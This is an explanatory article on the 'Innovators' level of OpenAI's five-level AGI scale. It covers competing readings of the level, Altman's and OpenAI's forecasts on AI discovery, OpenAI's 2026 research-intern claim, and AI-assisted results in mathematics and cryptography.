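# Level 4, "Innovators", in OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress

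## What does Level 4 mean on OpenAI's scale?

Level 4, "Innovators", is the second-highest level on a five-level scale that OpenAI drew up in 2024 to track its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", though others define it differently. Level 4 refers to AI that contributes to invention or discovery. It comes after "Agents", systems that act on a user's behalf, and before "Organizations", systems that do the work of a whole company or institution. Three descriptions of Level 4 are in circulation, and they differ on how much the AI has to contribute, so a result that satisfies one can fall well short of another.

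### How the scale became public

OpenAI showed the scale to its staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it on 11 July, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Bloomberg's article, republished by the South African site TechCentral, drew on an OpenAI spokesman's account of the meeting. Executives and other senior leaders had created the levels, which they considered a work in progress, and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board. They told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. They also demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4, the company's main model at the time. They thought the project showed something like human reasoning.

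OpenAI made one public statement that month. On 23 July it posted on X that the levels would help it and others "categorize and track AI progress" and that it would share more soon, as 311 Institute's *The 5 steps OpenAI thinks will lead to AI building and running* recounts.

The short definitions in the table below come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists in full. The last column shows what Bloomberg's reporters added in their article.

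| Level | Name | Definition in OpenAI's document | Detail in Bloomberg's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Several days of action on a user's behalf |
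| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The most advanced level |

### Three readings of "Innovators"

The row for Level 4 contains two different ideas. OpenAI's own wording, "AI that can aid in invention", leaves room for a human inventor whom the AI only helps (the assistance reading). Bloomberg's reporters wrote that Level 4 AI can "come up with new innovations", which makes the AI the source of the new thing (the origination reading). The reporters may only have been paraphrasing loosely, in which case their phrase is poor evidence of what OpenAI meant. But the fullest account of the level from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is closer to Bloomberg's phrase than to the company's document.

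Altman gave that account, the scientist reading, in a November 2024 interview with Garry Tan, the head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, which released it as *How To Build The Future* (2024). Altman said an innovator is "like a scientist" in that it can explore something "not well understood" over "a long period of time" and "just figure it out". Machine-made transcripts of the interview differ in small words but agree on these phrases.

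By then, reporters had been switching between the first two meanings for months, sometimes when covering the same event. Altman discussed the levels on stage with the head of T-Mobile in September 2024. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) described Level 4 as AI that "can help discover new information". McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level* (2024) described innovators as "capable of new scientific discoveries", without mentioning help.

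To see the differences, suppose a laboratory announces a new solid electrolyte that lets a battery charge in five minutes without catching fire.

On the assistance reading, a system qualifies for Level 4 if it aids in invention. Suppose a chemist chooses the problem, guesses that swapping one element for another in a known compound would help, and makes and tests the samples herself. The AI would still qualify if it read the literature, wrote the simulation code and removed forty weak candidates from her list.

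The origination reading is stricter because the AI has to come up with the compound itself, though the chemist can still set the problem and run the tests. For example, she asks for a safer electrolyte, and the AI proposes one that nobody in the field had considered.

Under the scientist reading, the AI's main achievement is explaining why cells of this type fail after a few hundred charges, which nobody yet knows, and the new material is almost a by-product. The AI works on the problem for months. It forms an explanation, chooses experiments that could prove it wrong, and tries another if the results contradict it, until it finds the cause. Technicians or robots may carry out the experiments, but the AI decides what to test and what the results mean.

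The scientist reading is more than a stricter version of the other two, because they concern inventions and Altman was describing the understanding of a phenomenon, which may or may not lead to a product. A system that spent a year explaining why cells fail would be much like Altman's scientist even if it invented nothing, while one that produced a brilliant compound in thirty seconds would be an originator but not much like his scientist.

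Altman's description doesn't specify who picks the question, so it would still fit if a person gave the AI the puzzle of the failing cells. Axios pointed out that none of the five levels refers to systems acting on their own initiative. *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, a 2026 paper on measuring self-directed behaviour in AI, says that even a Level 5 system could still be a tool, with no persistent identity of its own. A discovery can therefore count under any of the three readings even if a human chose the question, though it may be less impressive.

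Altman did not apply the demanding version consistently, even in the same interview. A few minutes before he gave it, Tan described a project from a hackathon built around o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. Camfer, a startup that makes design software, had used the model to improve an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) step by step, from a shape that would not fly to one with competitive lift. Tan said this sounded like Level 4, and Altman did not correct him. Altman replied that he had expected the step from Level 3 to Level 4 to be much harder than the one before it, but that this demonstration and a few others had convinced him that people could get "a huge amount of innovation" out of existing models by using them creatively. The project easily fits the assistance reading of Level 4. It fits the origination reading only loosely, because the work was done in a hackathon rather than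 over a long period and engineers already understand airfoils well.

### What the scale leaves out

Bloomberg's details include a rough yardstick for Level 2 (a person with a doctorate) and Level 3 (several days of work). None of the published descriptions of Level 4 contains a test, or a threshold for how new or important an innovation has to be, so the word could cover anything from a slightly better bottle cap to the transistor. It is also unclear whether one success would be enough or whether the system would have to innovate regularly, and whether discoveries in mathematics alone would count. Axios complained in July 2024 that AI companies, in defining AGI, might just be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another". The complaint was about "reasoning" and "human-level problem solving", but it applies at least as much to "innovators".

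In fairness to OpenAI, a good test would be hard to write. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into the same problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They proposed comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and problem solving, but not creativity. Psychologists commonly require a creative product to be both novel and of high quality, and the researchers observed that judgements of quality are subjective and vary by field, most of all when the product has entirely new features. They suggested testing abilities that feed into creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking. Such tests would help explain why a system does or doesn't innovate, but they wouldn't settle whether a particular compound or theorem counts as an innovation. The problem is probably milder in mathematics, where a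 proof is either right or wrong, though somebody still has to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

The scale also omits AGI, which is odd for a scale of progress towards it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would announce AGI at Level 5, at Level 4 once AI had helped to invent a cure for cancer, or at some future Level 6. The technology site The Decoder matched the charter's definition to Level 5, which is a reasonable guess, but OpenAI's published wording does not support that or any other placement. Most paid work is not research, so a system could easily reach Level 4 without meeting the charter's definition of AGI, for example if it made discoveries in chemistry but was hopeless at running a payroll. A system might also outperform people in most jobs without ever inventing anything.

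Goldman suspected that leaving AGI off the list suited OpenAI. Under the company's structure at the time, its board decided when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology did not extend past that point, so the label had commercial consequences. Altman told Tan that AGI had become a "badly overloaded word" that people used for different things, and that the levels were OpenAI's "best guess" at roughly the order in which things would happen. These explanations could both be true. OpenAI has since moved further from the term. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a new statement of principles from Altman that is less concerned with a future AGI than the 2018 charter was.

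### Do the levels form a ladder?

A more basic objection is that the scale lists separate applications of AI rather than levels, and that these could arrive in almost any order. Numbering them from 1 to 5 suggests that each kind of system has more of something than the one before, and that OpenAI knows the order in which they will arrive. Neither is obvious. Many people can work unsupervised for days without being able to solve the problems that someone with a doctorate can, so it is unclear why an agent (Level 3) must first be a reasoner of that standard (Level 2). Supermarkets and taxi firms can run without employing anyone with a doctorate, and few of them invent anything. An AI that did the work of a taxi firm would therefore be at Level 5, having apparently skipped Levels 2 and 4. A system that had excellent new ideas but lost track of its task after an hour on its own would be at Level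 4 but not at Level 3.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* treats OpenAI's levels as a measure of the "complexity ceiling" of the tasks an AI can perform. This is a natural way to read the list, but the levels are in the right order only if dispatching cabs for a taxi firm is a more complex task than explaining why a battery fails. OpenAI has published no measure of complexity that could settle this.

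Altman's own description avoids half of the objection, because a guess about the order of events doesn't need a single quantity behind it. Children usually walk before they speak in sentences, for example, but walking and talking aren't different amounts of the same thing. The other half still applies, because a guess about order can be wrong. Altman did offer a reason for part of the sequence. Axios reported that he said at the T-Mobile event that reaching Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", and it is plausible that better reasoning makes for better agents.

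Whether Level 4 belongs after Level 3 depends on the reading. The order holds for an AI scientist, because a system that investigates something for months must already be an agent that can work on its own for days. The order looks wrong on the assistance reading. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, commented in the 311 Institute article that AI innovators were in some ways already here, helping people generate ideas and write code. He was talking about chatbots, at a time when OpenAI placed itself at Level 1. The order is less clear on the origination reading, since a new idea can come out of a single exchange or weeks of work. If the levels can arrive out of order, we can't tell much from a statement such as "we have reached Level 3" about whether a system can innovate, and the scale is less useful for tracking progress, as OpenAI intended.

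Eight months before OpenAI's meeting, Google DeepMind researchers had avoided this problem by basing their levels only on how well systems perform compared with people. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) called a system "Competent" if it did at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it beat everyone. They rated narrow and general systems separately, and conceded that firm placements would need a standard set of benchmark tasks. Their Level 4 is "Virtuoso", which has no particular connection with invention. They thought this level best matched the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

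## When did OpenAI expect AI to make discoveries?

Altman and OpenAI have made several public forecasts about AI and discovery since 2024. Altman named Level 4 only in the first, in a November 2024 interview, and gave no date for it. In the later forecasts, he and OpenAI mostly gave dates but didn't mention the levels, so treating those as forecasts of Level 4 is an inference from similar wording.

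### The airfoil that changed Altman's mind

Altman told Tan in the Y Combinator interview that he had expected the step to Level 4 to be hard because he thought it would "require some medium-sized or larger new ideas", whereas agents would come from improving known methods. The Camfer airfoil and a few other demonstrations changed his mind.

Tan and his colleagues showed the airfoil project in another episode, Y Combinator's *Why The Next AI Breakthroughs Will Be In Reasoning, Not Scaling*. The user typed a request for five airfoils designed for a speed of 50 miles per hour. The request apparently also called for at least fifteen times as much lift as drag when the wing met the air at an angle of five degrees. OpenAI's o1 model wrote out the equations for the airflow. Camfer's software then opened SolidWorks, a widely used design program, clicked through it as a person would, and ran several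 simulations at once. The hosts said a mechanical engineer would normally have to do this work.

It was real engineering, but the problem was easy for a machine to make progress on. A person had stated the goal in numbers, and each simulation showed how close a shape came to it, so the system could get a long way by trying variants. Scientists studying a poorly understood phenomenon usually have neither a numerical goal nor that kind of feedback. The target was also modest. Many well-known airfoils have a ratio of lift to drag well above it, and Tan claimed only a "competitive" amount of lift for the result. Tan was not a neutral judge, since Y Combinator had funded Camfer and run the hackathon with OpenAI, and Altman had helped to pick the winners.

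Another project from the hackathon may have been among the "few others" that Altman had in mind. Diode Computer, a startup that automates circuit board design, asked o1 for a wearable heart-rate monitor, and the model read the data sheets and chose suitable components. The startup had tried the same prompts on GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, without success. This is better evidence for Altman's change of mind, because switching to a new model was enough to get a working result. But companies were already selling wearable heart-rate monitors. Both projects showed that a reasoning model could take over skilled design work, but they didn't show that Level 4 needed no new ideas.

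Altman's revised forecast can't be checked. He didn't say when Level 4 would arrive, and he now thought existing models could yield a "huge amount of innovation", which might mean almost anything.

### What Altman and OpenAI expected of 2026

Sam Altman first named a year for AI discoveries in May 2025, at an event that the investment firm Sequoia Capital holds for founders. An audience member asked where most of the value in AI would come from over the next twelve months. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman answers that 2025 would be a year of agents doing work, especially coding, and that in 2026 he would expect "AIs discovering new stuff". He added that AIs might "make some very large scientific discoveries or assist humans in doing that", so the forecast could come true whether Level 4 means AI that makes discoveries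 itself or AI that helps humans make them. He also called the whole answer an off-the-top-of-his-head guess.

A month later, Altman gave a similar timetable in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that 2025 had brought agents capable of "real cognitive work" and that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". He added that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

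This can reasonably be read as a forecast of Level 4. Altman lists agents first and systems that make discoveries second, as the scale does, and "figure out" is close to the "figure it out" of his 2024 description. But his next item is robots, which have no level on the scale; the scale's next level is Organizations. He also knew the scale well and could have named the level, so he may simply have been describing what he expected to happen next.

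"Novel insights" is harder to assess because Altman didn't define the phrase. An insight could be new to everyone or only to the person typing the question, and it could be anything from the proof of a famous conjecture to an observation about a spreadsheet. On a generous definition, the forecast had come true before he made it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already told *Nature* that there was "significant evidence that the models are capable of discovering novel insights". The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models* reports the remark but gives no example of such an insight and doesn't mention Level 4. Pachocki was saying that models could already do roughly what Altman forecast for the following year, though the two probably had insights of different sizes in mind. Pachocki was more cautious about AI working alone, and expected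 "substantial progress" in autonomous research by the end of the decade.

In September 2025 Altman made a looser forecast for 2030, again without naming a level. He told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" by then, as Fortune (2025) reported. The forecast was not specific to discovery, since chess programs had for decades been doing things that people cannot.

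Altman made a more useful forecast in October 2025, because he tied it to a product. He told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, was the first to give "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He meant "very tiny things", such as a model coming up with a new idea or being a useful collaborator on a paper. He thought there was "a chance" that GPT-6 would make a leap and "really do it". This was a weak commitment, but people could compare the two models once GPT-6 was released, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026.

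Cowen also asked what the head of a laboratory should do on the first morning with GPT-6. Altman did not mention Level 4, but suggested typing in the research questions the laboratory was stuck on, in the hope that the model would propose an idea or an experiment. This is close to the origination reading, because the AI comes up with the new idea while the scientists supply the question and do the laboratory work.

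OpenAI published its most careful forecast in *AI progress and recommendations* on 6 November 2025. The company expected AI in 2026 "to be capable of making very small discoveries". It was "pretty confident" it would have systems capable of "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond", though it said it could be wrong. The post doesn't mention Level 4 or the scale. It defines the goal as AI that discovers new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", which again covers two readings.

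In six months, the discoveries expected in 2026 had shrunk from possibly "very large" to "very small". Part of the reason is surely that Altman was speaking off the cuff in May, while more people review a company post. But the new forecast carried very little risk, because if GPT-5 was already doing "very tiny things" in science in October 2025, very small discoveries in 2026 were easy to predict. The forecast for 2028 is bolder, but it can't strictly fail, because OpenAI didn't say what would make a discovery significant and "2028 and beyond" has no end date.

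### Two goals with deadlines

About a week before that post, OpenAI (2025) had set two much more specific goals. On a livestream in late October, Pachocki said that the company aimed to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers, and a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028 that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. These were internal goals that OpenAI was making public for transparency. Pachocki warned that the dates could be "quite wrong", and Altman added that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

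Pachocki based the dates on the length of the tasks that models could complete, measured by how long they would take a person. He put this at about five hours for the models of the time, since they could match the best people in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly, partly because models could spend far more computing time on each problem. He thought it would be worth using entire data centres for a real scientific breakthrough.

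Both goals concern research on AI itself. An automated AI researcher would not have to explain why a battery fails or find a new drug, although OpenAI hoped that faster AI research would eventually help with such problems. The Information described automated AI research as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and one reason OpenAI had focused so heavily on its models' coding ability.

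The intern resembles the assistance reading of Level 4, because people decide what to investigate and the AI helps them. The automated researcher is closer to the scientist reading, since it would have to complete a large project by itself, presumably over weeks or months. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reported Pachocki's vision of "a whole research lab in a data center", which goes beyond a single scientist and starts to sound like Level 5. These comparisons are also inferences, since neither Pachocki nor Altman connected the goals to a level when they set them out.

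### How OpenAI judged that it had an intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal on time. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Heaven had already reported the "few days" standard in March. The definition is still lenient, because it doesn't specify how many such tasks the system must complete, how often it may fail or how much help it may have.

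OpenAI wrote that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", but did not say which measurement it had based this on. The one that attracted the most attention was the ratio of agent labour to human labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A workday is eight hours, so agents ran for an average of 24.8 hours for every eight hours that people worked. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked.

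The figure measures how long agents run, so eight hours of failed attempts count as much as eight hours of successful work. Someone who keeps four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays, even if only one agent produces anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise noted that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

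OpenAI also reported in the announcement that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and that the top tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown a lot. Fewer people were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

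Success rates come closer to measuring what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and even those tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition. The interventions don't refute OpenAI's claim, since an intern can also ask for help, but they suggest that the claim depended a good deal on the phrase "under human direction".

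OpenAI said its staff still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up very little of the text that agents produced. That statistic is consistent with the rest of the company's account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a decision may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes ten thousand lines.

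Newer figures from November 2026 are also mixed. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They checked training runs well but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI still described people as central to its work.

The wording of the second goal has become less ambitious. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated" researcher working "autonomously". In September 2026 OpenAI described one that would "work under human supervision", with the same deadline of March 2028. The change may reflect worries about safety more than doubts about ability. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki had just published an essay on the growing dangers of faster AI progress,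 in which he called on companies to slow down voluntarily.

### What became of the five levels

By 2026 OpenAI's leaders seem to have stopped using the scale in public. The September announcement concerned progress towards AI that does research, but OpenAI did not place its intern on any level. Altman and Pachocki also left the levels out of a note on the company's "third phase", which TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* covers, and instead set out goals, including the automated researcher. OpenAI does not appear to have announced that it was dropping the levels, and staff may still use them internally.

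The word "AGI" has lasted better. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed people to "the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He didn't say which level that era corresponded to. Three days later the company emphasized recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better ones. In a blog post that day, the programmer Simon Willison joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and guessed that the term was "their new AGI" (Willison, 2026).

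The change mostly helps anyone trying to hold OpenAI to its forecasts, because "an automated AI researcher by March 2028" can turn out to be false, whereas "Level 4" had no date or test. However, OpenAI still defines the goal and measures its own progress, and it has not explained how a working automated researcher would relate to the Innovators it described in 2024.

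## What has AI discovered, and how much did people contribute?

During 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In some cases people did little more than pose the problem, while in others they steered the search or had published the main strategy years earlier.

### Finding an answer and discovering one

GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, OpenAI staff mistakenly announced that it had solved the problems itself. Thomas Bloom, the English mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, had listed the ten as open only because he hadn't come across the papers. The search was useful, but it produced no new mathematics.

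According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, made a related mistake that Christmas. He posted an AI-written proof of Problem 333, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in 1977. Such cases were common. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Its system had solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

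By 4 January, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had got GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available paid model, to solve Problem 728, which concerns divisibility. This time nobody could find an earlier solution. The two had learned to present a problem to the model as easier than it was, because it made little progress when they told it that the answer was unknown.

A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but there is no comparable way to confirm that it is new. Doubt about novelty matters most for obscure problems. It is tiny for famous ones, because specialists would have noticed an earlier solution.

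### The unit distance problem

Among n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős rescaled the grid so that many of its diagonal distances were exactly 1, which gave n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, though very slowly.

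Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is much higher.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant that does not shrink as n grows.

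The model's proof did not give a value for δ. Soon afterwards, Sawin (2026) showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that it can be 0.014. The number of unit distances per point therefore grows at least in proportion to n^0.014, and multiplying this lower bound by ten takes about 10^71 times as many points. For any number of points a person could draw, Erdős's grid gives more unit distances. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and a fixed exponent must eventually overtake the grid's shrinking one. The 1984 limit allows δ to be as high as one third, about 24 times Sawin's value. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* gives a later value of about 0.0316, which Tseng reported in 2026.

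#### How the proof works

Erdős's grid depends on the fact that some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has sixteen neighbours at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1. Numbers with more prime factors that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, are sums of two squares in more ways, and so give more neighbours. In algebraic terms, the grid points are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1.

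The model replaced these with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, called number fields. Each number in one of these fields has f positions in the plane, one for each way of placing the field inside the complex numbers, so the relevant numbers form a lattice in 2f dimensions. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* gives the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose t ordinary primes that each break up, in the field, into f pairs of mirror-image factors. Picking one factor from every pair gives 2^(tf) combinations.
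2. These combinations fall into at most H^f classes, where H is a constant, so some class has at least (2^t/H)^f members. Comparing the members of that class produces equally many numbers whose f positions all lie exactly one unit from the origin.
3. Cut a bounded piece out of the lattice and keep only one of the f positions of each point, which gives a set of points in the plane. Any two lattice points that differ by one of the numbers from step 2 land exactly one unit apart.
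4. Let f grow. The number of points in the plane grows at most exponentially with f, and the number of unit distances per point also grows exponentially. The second quantity is therefore at least a fixed power of the first, which is where δ comes from.

The argument needs an infinite sequence of fields in which f grows while t and H stay the same, with 2^t larger than H. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, which they call infinite class field towers.

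Mathematicians had reasons for not trying this. Sawin explained one of them in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simplified proof with commentary. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take ever more points from it. This gives essentially his old bound whichever field one picks, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the size of the window fixed and let the field grow. Jacob Tsimerman, another contributor to the paper, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the degree of the fields grow, but found it a "very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

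#### What people did

People had little to do with the search itself. OpenAI was testing the model, which it had not built specially for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. An AI system wrote the prompt, a request for either a proof or a disproof with no hint about number fields. Another AI system graded the answer, and OpenAI says its staff examined the solution carefully only after that. They later sent a draft to outside mathematicians, who confirmed that it was correct.

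People contributed more before and after the search than during it. Alon and colleagues showed that the proof depends on ideas that Ellenberg and Venkatesh, Golod and Shafarevich, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had developed for other purposes. One contributor, Melanie Matchett Wood, complained that the AI-generated paper did not properly credit closely related work. Mathematicians then shortened the proof. Sawin saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many, and Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower.

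The result soon led to others. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) addresses a question about arrangements of points and lines. The original plan was to use number fields of high degree to reach an exponent of 4/5. A "decisive new idea", which the paper credits entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro, improved this to 2/3, the best possible value.

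Work on minimum spanning trees in November 2026 had a similar division of labour. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, such as distance. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented an algorithm that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

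### Navier–Stokes: 10,000 agents and a dispute

People steered OpenAI's next famous result, on the Navier–Stokes equations, much more. These equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether, under the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million reward.

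OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster, until the fluid's speed becomes infinite. A smooth outside force, which the official problem allows, sets the fluid moving from rest, and the fluid's total energy stays finite.

OpenAI began the work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff put AI agents to work on all the open ones and assigned the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes question to separate groups. They also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in a similar way.

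The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the researcher Dan Roberts compares this to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating" the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and finished roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

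Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, devised the basic strategy, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force too irregular to count for the prize, and the AI made it work with a smooth force.

Credit for that step is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been extending the same strategy with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof that the Euler equations break down under a smooth force. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work. OpenAI said that neither its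 researchers nor its agents had seen any of the work before its release, and acknowledged that the pair had proved the forced Euler result first. At first it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

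Even by OpenAI's account, rumours about other people's progress prompted the effort, and OpenAI's staff decided which problem would get the most computing power. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force.

### Proofs that people are still working to understand

3-SAT is a standard problem in computer science. Given n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them, the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that better methods can reduce the exponent only to some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it with algorithms that take 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent becomes a vanishing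 fraction of n as n grows.

Anthropic reported the least human involvement of any case here. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with "no human input", presumably meaning none after someone had set the problem. The model produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the proof also exists in Lean. According to the paper's web page, the text is mainly AI-generated and humans understand "some parts" of it.

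Neither discovery will help anyone solve a puzzle soon. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result matters because researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many proofs that other problems are hard.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder for people to follow. The hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines.

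Lean made it possible to check the proof within a day. A computer can verify the steps, but people still have to check that the code proves the right statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with a version that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independent checking programs. They certified both the statement and the proof.

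Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran separate checks that found no errors and began a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove outright.

Alpöge said he guided Claude's approach until the model "far outpaced" him near the end. An earlier attempt at the hypothesis involved much less guidance. In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematics to the model. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Anthropic reported that Claude then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". This produced a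 new partial result about the zeros, but not a proof. The contrast suggests that Alpöge's expertise mattered, though Claude may also have improved between August and November.

### Results outside mathematics

One discovery with a more direct bearing on technology concerned HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that is meant to withstand quantum computers. Researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would open it to attack, but had not established whether an attacker could find one. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview found one in 2026 while working "semi-autonomously", with occasional human guidance. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the work took about 60 hours and cut the estimated effort of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

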